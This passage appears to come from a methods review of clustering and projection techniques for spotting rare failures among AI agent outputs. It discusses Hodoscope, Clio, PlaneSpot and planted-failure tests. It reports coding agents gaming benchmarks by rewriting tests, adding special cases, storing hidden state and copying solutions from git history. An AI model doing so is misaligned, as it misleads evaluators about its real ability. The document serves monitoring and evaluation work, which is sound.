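| Blond men, different embedding | 6% | 2,048 | 93% | 68% |

*Of the repeated runs, 80% reached the figures for the 8s and 70% those for the lesions. All runs reached the other figures.*

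The 8s are the closest match to the running example, although there were roughly 240 of them in training. At the same precision and recall, a cluster in the running example would contain 37 of the 50 failures and about 31 ordinary outputs. A reviewer who read five outputs from it would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Only about 50 of the 4,795 training images showed water birds on land, almost exactly the proportion in the example. But GEORGE found them using a single dimension that measures how far an image lies on the right or wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking out images that the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. It worked much better than UMAP on these images, but it requires the correct labels, which a team doesn't have when its agent passes a test by rewriting it.

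The last row of the table comes from a general-purpose image embedding with 2,048 dimensions. Sohoni and colleagues found that clustering it directly generally worked somewhat better than reducing it with UMAP first. But on the digits, the 8s never formed their own cluster in this embedding, so the choice of embedding seems to have mattered more than the number of dimensions. The silhouette score is not a reliable way to choose between full and reduced dimensions, because for the blond men it was lower for the embedding that worked better.

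### PlaneSpot and Domino

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested two-dimensional clustering more systematically in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Their method, PlaneSpot, also starts from the classifier's internal activations. It reduces them to two dimensions with scvis, a relative of t-SNE, and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these three coordinates.

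PlaneSpot was tested on classifiers trained on artificial images of shapes. One to three chosen subgroups were given wrong labels, so it was known exactly where each classifier would fail. A method counted as discovering a subgroup if at least 80% of the subgroup's images fell in clusters where at least 80% of the images belonged to that subgroup. PlaneSpot discovered 88% of the subgroups on average. Domino, a 2022 method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, discovered 64%. It uses PCA to reduce a general image embedding to 128 dimensions. On photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%, the rates fell to 48% for PlaneSpot and 38% for Domino.

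PlaneSpot and Domino use different embeddings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of dimensions. Plumb and colleagues also varied that number within PlaneSpot. The discovery rate was 85% with two dimensions, 86% with four, 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. Replacing scvis with two-dimensional t-SNE gave 86%, while two-dimensional PCA gave 70%.

The fall at higher dimensions may come from the clustering algorithm rather than the reduction. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for every number needed to describe a cluster. If clusters can stretch in any direction, describing each one takes 10 numbers with two dimensions plus confidence, and 171 with sixteen plus confidence. For 5,000 outputs, an extra cluster would have to improve the model's log-likelihood by about 43 with two dimensions and 728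 with sixteen. A small group might therefore not get its own cluster in sixteen dimensions, even if it were distinct. HDBSCAN has no such penalty, so these results are not strong evidence against using it in ten dimensions.

PlaneSpot also depends heavily on knowing the right answers. In tuning runs on 20 other classifiers, the discovery rate was 95% with the confidence coordinate and 57% without it. The classifier's internal numbers may also help, because training on wrong labels pushes the affected images towards another class. There is no comparable reason to expect a general text embedding to separate rewritten tests from genuine repairs.

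PlaneSpot, Domino and one of the two other methods compared were worse at finding rarer subgroups than more common ones. Plumb and colleagues defined each subgroup by five to seven features, such as the colour or texture of a shape. If each feature has two equally likely values, a subgroup defined by five features makes up about 3% of the images, and one defined by seven makes up about 0.8%.

Many of the misses occurred because a method merged several failing subgroups into one cluster. Plumb and colleagues inspected ten cases where PlaneSpot had done this, and in eight the subgroups were easy to tell apart by eye in the two-dimensional plot. In real image collections, they also found known problem groups in small or oddly shaped clusters that a standard algorithm would probably not return. A team that clusters first should therefore still look at the plot, because a person may notice a group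 that the algorithm has merged with others.

None of these experiments varies the size of a rare group while keeping its distance from the majority fixed, so a team can't use them to decide how many dimensions to keep when looking for ten failures. A team with known or planted failures can run that test on its own embeddings by hiding groups of 50, 20 and 10 failures among the ordinary outputs and clustering the data in 2, 5, 10, 20 and all 3,072 dimensions. It can then record the precision and recall of the cluster with the most failures for each combination of group size and number of dimensions.

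## How teams that evaluate AI systems cluster and plot outputs

Published pipelines for studying AI outputs look for groups on the plot, in a reduced version of the embeddings, or in the full-dimensional embeddings. None of the pipelines below was tested by hiding groups of 50, 20 and 10 failures among ordinary outputs. Hodoscope, the tool for reviewing agents' actions, comes closest to such a test. Its paper describes searching a t-SNE plot for misbehaviour and measuring how many actions a reviewer would have to read before finding some.

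### How Hodoscope builds its map

Zhong and colleagues designed Hodoscope to find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, which automated judges can miss. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used the command "git log" to find the finished fix in a project's version history. The model labelled the action "a routine investigation step" and flagged the problem only after they had described the exploit. Hodoscope therefore only sets the reading order and leaves the verdict to a person.

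The tool needs at least two groups of transcripts, such as several models on one benchmark or one model on two versions of a task. It works in seven steps:

1. It splits each transcript into single actions, each consisting of a command and the response to it.
2. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt forbids the names of libraries, files and functions.
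3. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
4. The tool copies actions from the smaller groups until every group is as large as the largest, with a little random noise so that the copies are not identical.
5. t-SNE projects all the points to two dimensions.
6. The tool drops the copies, estimates how densely each group fills each part of the plot, and subtracts the density of the other groups.
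7. It ranks the actions for review.

Zhong and colleagues tuned the summary prompt on 19 ordinary actions so that agents doing the same thing in different codebases would produce similar embeddings. They tried PCA, UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP for the projection, but chose t-SNE because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

The copying in step 4 can change which small groups remain distinct in the projection. Suppose one group has 1,000 actions and the largest has 5,000. Each action in the smaller group then appears five times, so ten similar failures become 50 points, enough to fill one another's neighbour lists at a perplexity of 30. An isolated failure becomes a group of five. The largest group isn't copied, so its rare failures gain no extra points.

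### Subtracting the other groups

To estimate density, the tool places a small bell-shaped bump on every dot and adds up the bumps. Let *f*(*x*) be the density of the group under review at a point *x* on the plot, scaled so that each group's total is 1. With *K* groups in all, the density difference is

Δ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*)

where the sum runs over the other groups. The plot is red where Δ is positive and blue where it is negative.

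The ranking starts with the action that has the largest Δ. The tool then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight between 0 and 1, which rises with Δ, by the action's distance on the plot from the nearest action already picked. It picks the action with the highest score and repeats the process. Because distance raises the score, the reviewer sees actions from new regions of the plot instead of twenty from the same cluster.

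The subtraction removes routine actions, which all agents perform, but it also removes any misbehaviour that all groups share. If a team compares its coding agent with an older version that rewrites tests just as often, Δ is close to zero at the failures, even if they form a clearly separate cluster. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also warn that a behaviour seen in very few runs may form no visible cluster.

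The smoothing also makes small groups harder to see. The width of each bump is 1.06 times the standard deviation of the dots, divided by the fifth root of their number. For 5,000 dots that fill a disc evenly, the width is about a tenth of the disc's radius. Even if all 50 failures land on one spot, they raise the density there by only 54% of the plot's average. Ten failures raise it by 11%, and a single failure by 1%.

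Chance alone produces differences of about 10% between two groups of 5,000 dots scattered independently over the same disc. The 50 failures would therefore stand out in red, but the ten would not, even if t-SNE had drawn them as a completely separate cluster. By the same calculation, the 79 "git log" actions that formed a prominent cluster among 4,006 actions could raise the density by up to 97% of the average.

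### What the tool found

The most convincing result comes from Commit0, a benchmark that strips most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and noticed a red cluster of version-history commands for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's makers had left the original code in the project's history, and the agent was copying it. This flaw was previously unknown. After the maintainers removed the history and ran the evaluation again, the scores of five models fell:

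| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of 1/16, so they probably come from 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, while each of the other models solved two fewer. Ordinary variation between runs could partly explain a loss of two tasks, but a loss of five is harder to explain that way. MiniMax-M2.5's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect once it had to write the code itself.

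The other two findings were already known. The 79 "git log" actions came from iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model. Its developers had tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, using outdated files that exposed future fixes. Zhong and colleagues compared the model with four others and found the exploit again, under what they describe as blind conditions.

The third testbed, ImpossibleBench, consists of coding tasks with no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5 on these tasks with GPT-5 on the original, solvable ones revealed separate clusters for editing tests, adding special cases to the code and storing hidden state to satisfy the tests. Two of the tool's three authors had also created ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looks like, and an outsider might have needed to read more than the 12 actions they did.

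### How much a reviewer has to read

Zhong and colleagues also measured the effort without a human reviewer. They wrote simple rules to identify clear misbehaviour, such as any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench. In each testbed, they ranked the actions of one target group and recorded the position of the first action that matched a rule. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

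| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without subtracting other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

*Matching actions made up 17.3% of the target group on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench.*

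The full method found misbehaviour 6 to 23 times sooner than random review. On two of the testbeds, reading the densest regions of the target group first, without the subtraction, achieved most of that gain. The comparison group was essential only on ImpossibleBench, where misbehaviour was rarest.

Without density weighting, the tool spreads its picks evenly over the plot, which did worse than random sampling on all three testbeds. This is probably because a tight cluster's share of the plot's area is smaller than its share of the dots, so even coverage gives it fewer picks. Reviewers who sample a plot by eye, taking a few dots from each region, may undersample tight clusters in the same way.

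Dropping the summaries hurt results most on SWE-bench, where the first match came no sooner than it would in random order. This supports the earlier point that raw text tends to group by codebase. Replacing the models that write and embed the summaries with weaker ones from 2024 made little difference.

The ImpossibleBench result is the closest to the running example, because in both the failure is editing tests and makes up about 1% of the data. But there were 297 such actions, about 150 in each half. Even the smallest of the three sets, on SWE-bench, had 132, about 66 in each half. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about a group of ten.

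The ranks also depend on the reviewer already knowing which group to examine. Commit0 had 15 models, each with its own ranking, so a reviewer who didn't know this would read 15 actions to see the top of every list, which is still very little work. Recognising the misbehaviour is a more serious difficulty. A single "git log" looks as innocent to a person as it did to Claude, and the rule for SWE-bench counts every use of the command as a match, including any harmless uses. The plot may help here, because a cluster of such commands that is much denser for one model than for the others is more suspicious than any single command.

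### Why the HDBSCAN comparison does not settle the question

Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN to the same two-dimensional t-SNE coordinates that their own method used, so both methods lost any group that the projection had scattered. HDBSCAN's ranks of 4, 20 and 87 therefore do not show whether a plot is better than clustering in 3,072 dimensions for finding misbehaviour.

They also used HDBSCAN to detect outliers in the target group. They fitted it only to the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions from worst to best fit with the resulting clusters. This ranking favours odd actions whether they occur once or a hundred times, so it doesn't use the fact that the target group's misbehaviour forms a dense cluster. HDBSCAN also gives everything it labels as noise a membership strength of zero, so many actions probably tied for first place.

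Zhong and colleagues tried minimum cluster sizes in powers of two for HDBSCAN and used the known answers to keep the best one for each testbed, which gave HDBSCAN an advantage. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, so a team without the answers would have had trouble choosing one.

A fairer test would cluster all the actions in the full-dimensional space, count how many in each cluster come from each group, and start the review with the clusters that come mostly from the target group. This might work better than smoothed density for very small sets of failures. If the two groups are the same size, ten actions drawn at random all come from the target group only about once in 1,000 times. Ten failures could therefore stand out in the counts if the clustering isolates them, even though they barely register in the density difference. Actions from the same transcript are not independent, so the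 team should count transcripts instead.

### Using the finds to improve an automated judge

Once a reviewer has found a kind of cheating on the plot, a team can describe it to an automated judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from the ImpossibleBench clusters to the instructions of four judges. The probability that a judge gives a random cheating transcript a higher suspicion score than a random honest one rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1, and hardly changed for GPT-5.4-nano.

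For GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four judges, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, that judge's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular patterns. A team should therefore test such examples on labelled transcripts before relying on them.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models. Claude summarises each conversation without private details, an embedding model turns the summary into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the summaries using all 768. Claude names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from it and 50 of the nearest summaries outside it. The tool uses UMAP only for display, to place the conversations on a map that staff can browse, with n_neighbors set to 15.

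Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

When Clio is used for research, it drops every cluster with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy. Anthropic turns this filter off when it looks for violations of its rules, but the number of clusters still limits which small groups k-means can separate. Tamkin and colleagues keep that number secret because it would help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it getting its own cluster.

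Tamkin and colleagues say that a million conversations gave thousands of clusters. If there were 5,000, each would average 200 conversations, and a group of ten could easily end up inside a larger cluster. The researchers also say that Clio may group rare topics badly, cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

In its main accuracy test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The 5% rate implies about 20 categories of roughly 1,000 conversations each, so the test does not measure how well Clio finds rare groups.

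Comparing two scores within each cluster is more useful for evaluators. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but clusters with high ratings and few flags revealed content the classifiers were missing, such as translations of sexually explicit text. A team evaluating a coding agent could compare each cluster's pass rate with a reviewer's suspicion score. A cluster of runs in which the agent rewrote the tests should be high on both.

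Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR had each used it to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that future studies will require substantially more users per cluster. Privacy testers had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The change protects users but will also hide more small groups.

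The outside researchers see only the clusters, so they cannot search the conversations for what the clustering missed. Entrants in an industrial agent competition were in a similar position. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition platform kept its data private and gave clustered feedback on failures.

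The appendix also warns that the prompt can create false groups of failures. If it asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong, and the clusters will exaggerate how often things fail. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". The same advice applies to any team that embeds descriptions of errors.

### Other pipelines

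*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised chatbots, runs HDBSCAN on a 20-dimensional UMAP projection and, as recommended earlier, makes a separate two-dimensional one for display. The minimum cluster size is 1% or 0.5% of the data, which for 5,000 outputs would be 50 or 25. The group of 50 would just qualify at 1% if HDBSCAN kept every member, but the group of ten would be too small to form a cluster at either setting.

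*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which supplied the original data, used the same number of dimensions and a minimum cluster size of 80 for 8,011 prompts. HDBSCAN found 22 clusters and left 30% of the prompts, about 2,400, as outliers. Anyone searching for rare failures would have to include those outliers.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, clustered 51,693 chatbot responses that an automated judge had labelled as harmful to simulated users in crisis. They applied k-means to embeddings of 4,096 numbers, then applied it again within each cluster, and chose the number of clusters by silhouette score. This gave four clusters divided into 15 smaller ones. They used UMAP only to display the clusters.

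One of the 15 consisted of 810 responses, nearly all of them bare refusals from Llama 4 Maverick. These made up 1.6% of the data, so k-means in full dimension can isolate a rare group if its members are similar enough. The second round of clustering probably helped, because the refusals made up 5.3% of the larger cluster that contained them. The smallest of the 15 had 431 responses, or 0.8% of the data. The 50 failures in the running example make up a similar share of their data but are far fewer in number.

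*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) reports much smaller clusters. Parupudi had GPT-3.5 Turbo solve 1,000 school mathematics problems, embedded every sentence of its solutions, and ran HDBSCAN on the full embeddings. He scored each cluster by the share of its sentences that came from correct solutions. The lowest score was 0%, for a cluster of 11 sentences about counting combinations, such as pizza toppings, under restrictions.

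Parupudi checked the highlighted clusters with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of such an uneven split between right and wrong if the cluster made no difference. The probability was below 5% for all of them. But the cluster numbers go up to at least 172, and testing that many could produce up to about nine results below 5% by chance.

The test also treats sentences as independent, but every sentence in a wrong solution counts as wrong. The 11 sentences about combinations may come from only one or two problems. If they all came from one, the 0% score would reflect a single wrong answer, which had a 15% chance of occurring anyway. Counting solutions instead of sentences would avoid this.

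| Source | Items grouped | Dimensions for grouping | Method | Dimensions for display | Treatment of small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Agent actions | 2 | Density difference | 2 (same plot) | Measures rank of known misbehaviour; at least 132 cases per testbed |
| Kirk and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | 20 | HDBSCAN | 2 (separate) | Excludes groups below 1% or 0.5% |
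| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Harmful responses | 4,096 (full) | Nested k-means | 2 | Sets a minimum of 50; smallest found has 431 |
| Parupudi | Sentences in solutions | Full | HDBSCAN | None | Tests highlighted clusters, some with only 11 sentences |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Conversation summaries | 768 (full) | K-means | 2 | Drops small clusters except in safety work |

The pipelines from earlier sections also vary. *FailureScope* clusters UMAP output, while *PROBELLM* and *ProbeAgent* group failures by their embeddings. These choices are weak evidence about how many dimensions work best, because the studies had different aims and none appears to have compared several numbers of dimensions on its own data.

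Only Parupudi tests whether small clusters might be accidental. The test guards against false alarms, but it can't detect a group that the algorithm has merged with the majority or labelled as noise. Zhong and colleagues had a set of known misbehaviour cases, so they could measure such misses by deleting all but 50, 20 or 10 of those cases and running the pipeline again.

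## Drawing the plot and checking it against the full data

A small group of failures can also disappear because the team plotted only a sample of its outputs, or because the plotting software drew other points over it. Both problems are easy to prevent. Losses caused by the t-SNE or UMAP projection itself are harder to prevent, but a team can measure them by comparing the plot with the full-dimensional embeddings.

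### Plotting a sample

t-SNE and UMAP become slow on large datasets, so people often plot a random sample. Some software does this automatically. The Embedding Projector, a browser tool from TensorFlow, samples the data down before running either method and displays a notice to that effect.

Suppose a team has 100,000 outputs and plots a random sample of 5,000. Each output has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so a group of 50 failures has 2.5 members in the plot on average. The chance that none appear is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A more common problem is that too few failures remain to form a group. The sample has a 90% chance of containing at most four of them, and by the earlier calculation, t-SNE and UMAP must then assign part of each failure's affinity to ordinary outputs. Sampling therefore tends to turn a compact group into a few nearly isolated outputs.

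Splitting all the outputs across 20 plots does not help, because each plot still has only 2.5 of the failures on average. It is better to cluster all 100,000 outputs first and plot up to 50 from each cluster. This thins out the large clusters but keeps the small ones whole, so the plot includes every failure if the clustering isolates them. But a team with 100,000 outputs may not need to sample, since the t-SNE map of biomedical research described earlier shows 21 million papers.

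### Dots hidden under other dots

Overplotting means drawing points on top of one another. In an example from HoloViews' *Working with large data using datashader*, later points cover earlier ones with only 1,000 points plotted.

The damage depends on the number of dots and the order of drawing. Suppose dots 6 pixels wide evenly fill a disc 1,000 pixels across. A later dot hides the centre of an earlier one if it lands within 3 pixels of it. The chance that the centre of a failure's dot stays visible is then:

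| Order of drawing | 5,000 dots | 100,000 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 84% | 3% |
| Random order | 92% | 27% |
| Failures last | 100% | 100% |

*An illustration that ignores overlap among the failures. Real plots have crowded regions, where more dots disappear.*

The plotting library ggplot2 draws dots in the order of the data table, according to *How to deal with overplotting without being fooled* (Diving into Genetics and Genomics). Tables of agent runs are often sorted by date, task or model, so all of one model's failures could end up underneath other dots. De Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing larger groups first or putting the dots in random order. A team that doesn't know its groups yet can use clusters found in the full-dimensional data as the groups. If it colours the dots by a suspicion score, it can draw the most suspicious ones last so that they stay visible.

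Making the dots transparent reveals crowded regions but makes isolated dots faint. At 10% opacity, ten dots on the same spot reach a combined opacity of 65%, while an isolated failure stays at 10% and is easy to overlook. Large groups can disappear too. In an example from PyViz, transparency made a category of 10,000 points invisible, presumably because the points were too spread out to overlap much.

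Overlap can also make a group look like a single output. *Handling overlapping points* explains that this happens even in small datasets when several observations have the same values. If an agent gives the same refusal 50 times, the 50 embeddings are identical, and the dots may lie so close together that they look like one. The team can count duplicates before plotting and draw one larger dot for each set.

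### How analysts use the plots

Even a well-drawn plot can mislead people who read too much into it. Jeon and colleagues found 312 papers for their review of t-SNE and UMAP in visual analytics and kept 136, of which 75 included t-SNE and 31 included UMAP. Based on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they judged the two methods suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or the separation of labelled classes. Analysts used them for both suitable and unsuitable tasks, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar among papers that appeared after well-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019).

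Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the plot was attractive or easy to interpret, and four had done so without understanding what the settings do. Three had chosen UMAP because they feared reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. Among eight specialists interviewed separately, five said the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP makes alternatives seem like too much trouble. Two suggested people prefer plots with well-separated clusters.

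Preferring the tidiest plot is risky in a search for failures, because that plot may also place the most stray outputs inside clusters. A team should choose its settings before seeing any plots, or examine several and keep a record of all of them.

The claim that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers conflicts with the theorem and experiments described earlier, in which both methods moved outliers close to other points or into clusters. Jeon and colleagues base this claim largely on a user study in which people identified outliers best with these two methods. People may be good at spotting the outliers that a plot shows, but that doesn't help them find an outlier that the projection has moved into a cluster. By the review's standards, a team that searches a t-SNE plot for isolated failures is using it correctly, so the review may understate this kind of misuse.

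### Why average quality scores miss small groups

Several standard measures compare a plot with the full data. One is neighbour recall, the share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that the plot keeps. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the plot but not in full dimension. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in full dimension but not on the plot. Amirani (2026), in *A Unified Toolkit for Evaluating Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques*, gives the formula for trustworthiness:

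*T*(*k*) = 1 − 2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*ᵢⱼ − *k*)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours *j* of point *i*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i* in full dimension. A false neighbour that ranks 11th when *k* is 10 therefore barely lowers the score, while one that ranks 4,000th lowers it a lot. Continuity uses the same formula but sums over lost neighbours, using their ranks on the plot.

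All three measures are usually reported as averages over all points, which can conceal the loss of a small group. Suppose a plot of 5,000 outputs is perfect except that it scatters the 50 failures at random over the majority. With *k* at 10, the scores are roughly:

| Measure | Average over all 5,000 outputs | Average over the 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recall | 98% | 0% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.985 | 0.50 |
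| Continuity | 0.995 | 0.50 |

*A calculation for the running example, not a measurement.*

The failures' own lost neighbours lower the mean recall by at most one percentage point. The other point comes from ordinary outputs that now have a failure among their neighbours on the plot. A drop of this size would be easy to miss, since even the good t-SNE plot of mouse brain cells had a recall of only 60%. The overall trustworthiness and continuity also look excellent, even though the failures score near 0.50, about what random placement would produce.

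Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, point out that a single score cannot show where a projection is bad, so their tool for inspecting t-SNE plots measures how well the plot preserves each neighbourhood. A team can do the same by averaging recall within each cluster found in the full-dimensional data and examining the clusters with the lowest averages.

Low recall within a cluster doesn't always mean that the plot has scattered it. If the 50 failures form an island but the projection shuffles them inside it, only about two of each failure's ten nearest neighbours stay the same, so recall is about 20%. The team should also calculate what share of each output's neighbours on the plot comes from its own cluster. This share is 100% for the shuffled island and about 1% for the scattered failures.

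Individual pairs of points are worth checking too. In a t-SNE plot of 500 handwritten digits, Amirani found a 5 among the 9s. The 5 was also close to a 9 in the original data, and the two images looked almost the same, so the plot was right. But the plot wrongly separated two similar 8s. They were near neighbours in the original data, but in the plot one ranked about 240th among the other's neighbours.

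### Finding the step that lost the group

These measures show that a group is missing, but not whether t-SNE or UMAP lost it when building the graph of neighbours or when laying out the points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) measures the quality of the graph before layout, using labels for the groups an analyst expects to see.

For each point, precision is the total weight of its links to points with the same label, divided by the total weight of all its links. Recall is

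*R* = *t* / (*t* + α*f* + (1 − α)*u*)

where *t* is the number of points with the same label that it has a link to, *f* the number with the same label that it has no link to, and *u* the number with the same label that it cannot reach even through a chain of links within the group. If α is 1, full recall requires a direct link to every other member. If α is 0, a chain is enough. This recall concerns links in the graph and is different from the neighbour recall above. The method averages the scores within each label first and then across labels, so 50 failures count as much as 4,950 ordinary outputs.

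Van der Hoorn and colleagues built t-SNE graphs for three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, every link joined two points in the same cluster (perfect precision), but very few of the possible links within clusters were present (low recall), and the plot broke each cluster into many pieces. At 5, all the points in each cluster were connected, directly or through other points, and at 68 every point was linked to all the others in its cluster. Precision then fell to 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and 0.37 at 149, close to the 0.33 expected if points were linked at random.

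The perfect precision at 68 is surprising, because a point in a group of 50 has only 49 possible neighbours in that group. By the entropy formula given earlier, at least 7.7% of its affinity must go to other clusters. Precision is probably still perfect because van der Hoorn and colleagues drop the weakest t-SNE links, which together make up 10% of the total weight. Dropping them keeps the graph manageable but could also remove the many weak links between a group of ten failures and the majority. A team checking a very small group should keep all the links when it calculates precision.

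The method can also reveal errors in the layout. Van der Hoorn and colleagues used UMAP to plot 19,029 nerve fibre paths from eight bundles in a brain. In one plot, one bundle seemed to cut another in two. But recall for the divided bundle was very high even with α at 0, so links within the bundle connected nearly all of it. When they ran UMAP again with the same settings, it drew the bundle in one piece.

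Suppose the 50 failures are scattered on the plot. If their precision and recall in the graph are high, the layout separated them, and the team can try another random seed, a longer run or a third dimension. If precision and recall are low, the team should go back to the neighbour test in full dimension. A good result on that test suggests that the value of perplexity or n_neighbors is unsuitable, while a poor result means that the embedding never grouped the failures.

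There may be no single setting that suits every group. For the nerve fibres, a search for the best average t-SNE score gave a perplexity of 606, but one bundle became fully connected only at 1,331. At such high values, several other bundles moved closer together. A team that tunes its plot for the best average score could similarly choose a setting that suits large groups of outputs and hides small ones.

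The method needs labels, so it works for known failures, planted failures, or clusters found in the full-dimensional data. It doesn't work for a single isolated failure, which has no other group members to link to, so its precision is 0 however good the graph is.

### Outlier scores in full dimension

Finding isolated failures requires a score that doesn't depend on the plot. A simple one is the distance from each output to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the full-dimensional data. For 5,000 outputs, this takes about 12.5 million distance calculations, which a laptop can do quickly. The team then reads the outputs with the highest scores.

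Amirani's experiments include a case where such a score would have helped. The data had 1,000 two-feature points in a dense cluster, a sparse cluster and one obvious outlier. t-SNE put the outlier at the edge of the sparse cluster, and UMAP put it inside the cluster. Someone who saw only the plots would have had no reason to suspect that the point was unusual, but its distance to its nearest neighbour in the original data would have shown that it was. This was one outlier in one dataset with one random seed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

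The choice of *k* determines the size of group that the score can find. In the running example, outputs are 0.8 from others in their own group and 1.13 from everything else. If the majority consists of codebases with 165 outputs each, the scores are:

| Output | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 60 | *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated failure | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| One of 10 failures | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
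| One of 50 failures | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary output | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

*An illustration with equal distances within and between groups.*

An output's score jumps once *k* reaches the size of its group. At *k* = 1, only the isolated failure stands out, and at *k* = 200, nothing does. Calculating the score for several values of *k* therefore shows that a group is unusual and roughly how large it is.

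Real distances vary, so the jumps will be less clear. Outputs from a varied codebase may also have high scores without being failures. Dividing each score by the average score of the output's neighbours partly corrects for this, but it can hide a compact group whose members all have equally high scores, so both versions are worth checking.

The team can also colour each dot by its score and draw the highest-scoring dots last, so that an isolated failure stands out even when the projection has put it in the middle of a cluster.

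### A test with planted failures

With the checks so far, a team can tell whether a plot has hidden a particular group. To learn how often its whole procedure misses groups of different sizes, the team can extend the planted-failure test suggested earlier for clustering to plots. Nobody seems to have published such a test for plots of AI outputs, so the following design is a proposal.

The team needs 5,000 ordinary outputs and a pool of considerably more than 200 known failures of one kind, from varied tasks.

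1. Draw 1, 5, 10, 50 or 200 failures at random from the pool and swap them for the same number of ordinary outputs.
2. Make the plots and clusters with settings chosen in advance. These might be t-SNE at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, UMAP with 5, 15 and 50 neighbours, and HDBSCAN both in full dimension and after a reduction to ten dimensions.
3. Record whether each plot and each clustering recovers the failures.
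4. Repeat this 20 times for each group size, with newly drawn failures and a new random seed each time.

This produces 100 datasets and 600 plots, too many for people to inspect, so a program has to score most of them. For groups of five or more, it can count a plot as a success if at least half of the failures' nearest neighbours on the plot are other failures. It should use ten neighbours for the larger groups, nine for a group of ten and four for a group of five. A clustering succeeds if at least one cluster contains at least half of the failures and failures make up at least half of that cluster. For a single failure, the program can check whether an outlier score ranks it in the top 100, both on the plot's coordinates and on the full embeddings.

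The program cannot tell whether a person would notice the group. Reviewers should therefore look at a random selection of the plots, without labels, and choose 100 outputs to read from each. Some plots should contain no planted failures, and reviewers should not know which. Other reviewers can read 100 outputs chosen from the clusters, including the noise. The results are then comparable with reading 100 outputs at random, which finds at least one failure this often:

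| Number of planted failures | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |
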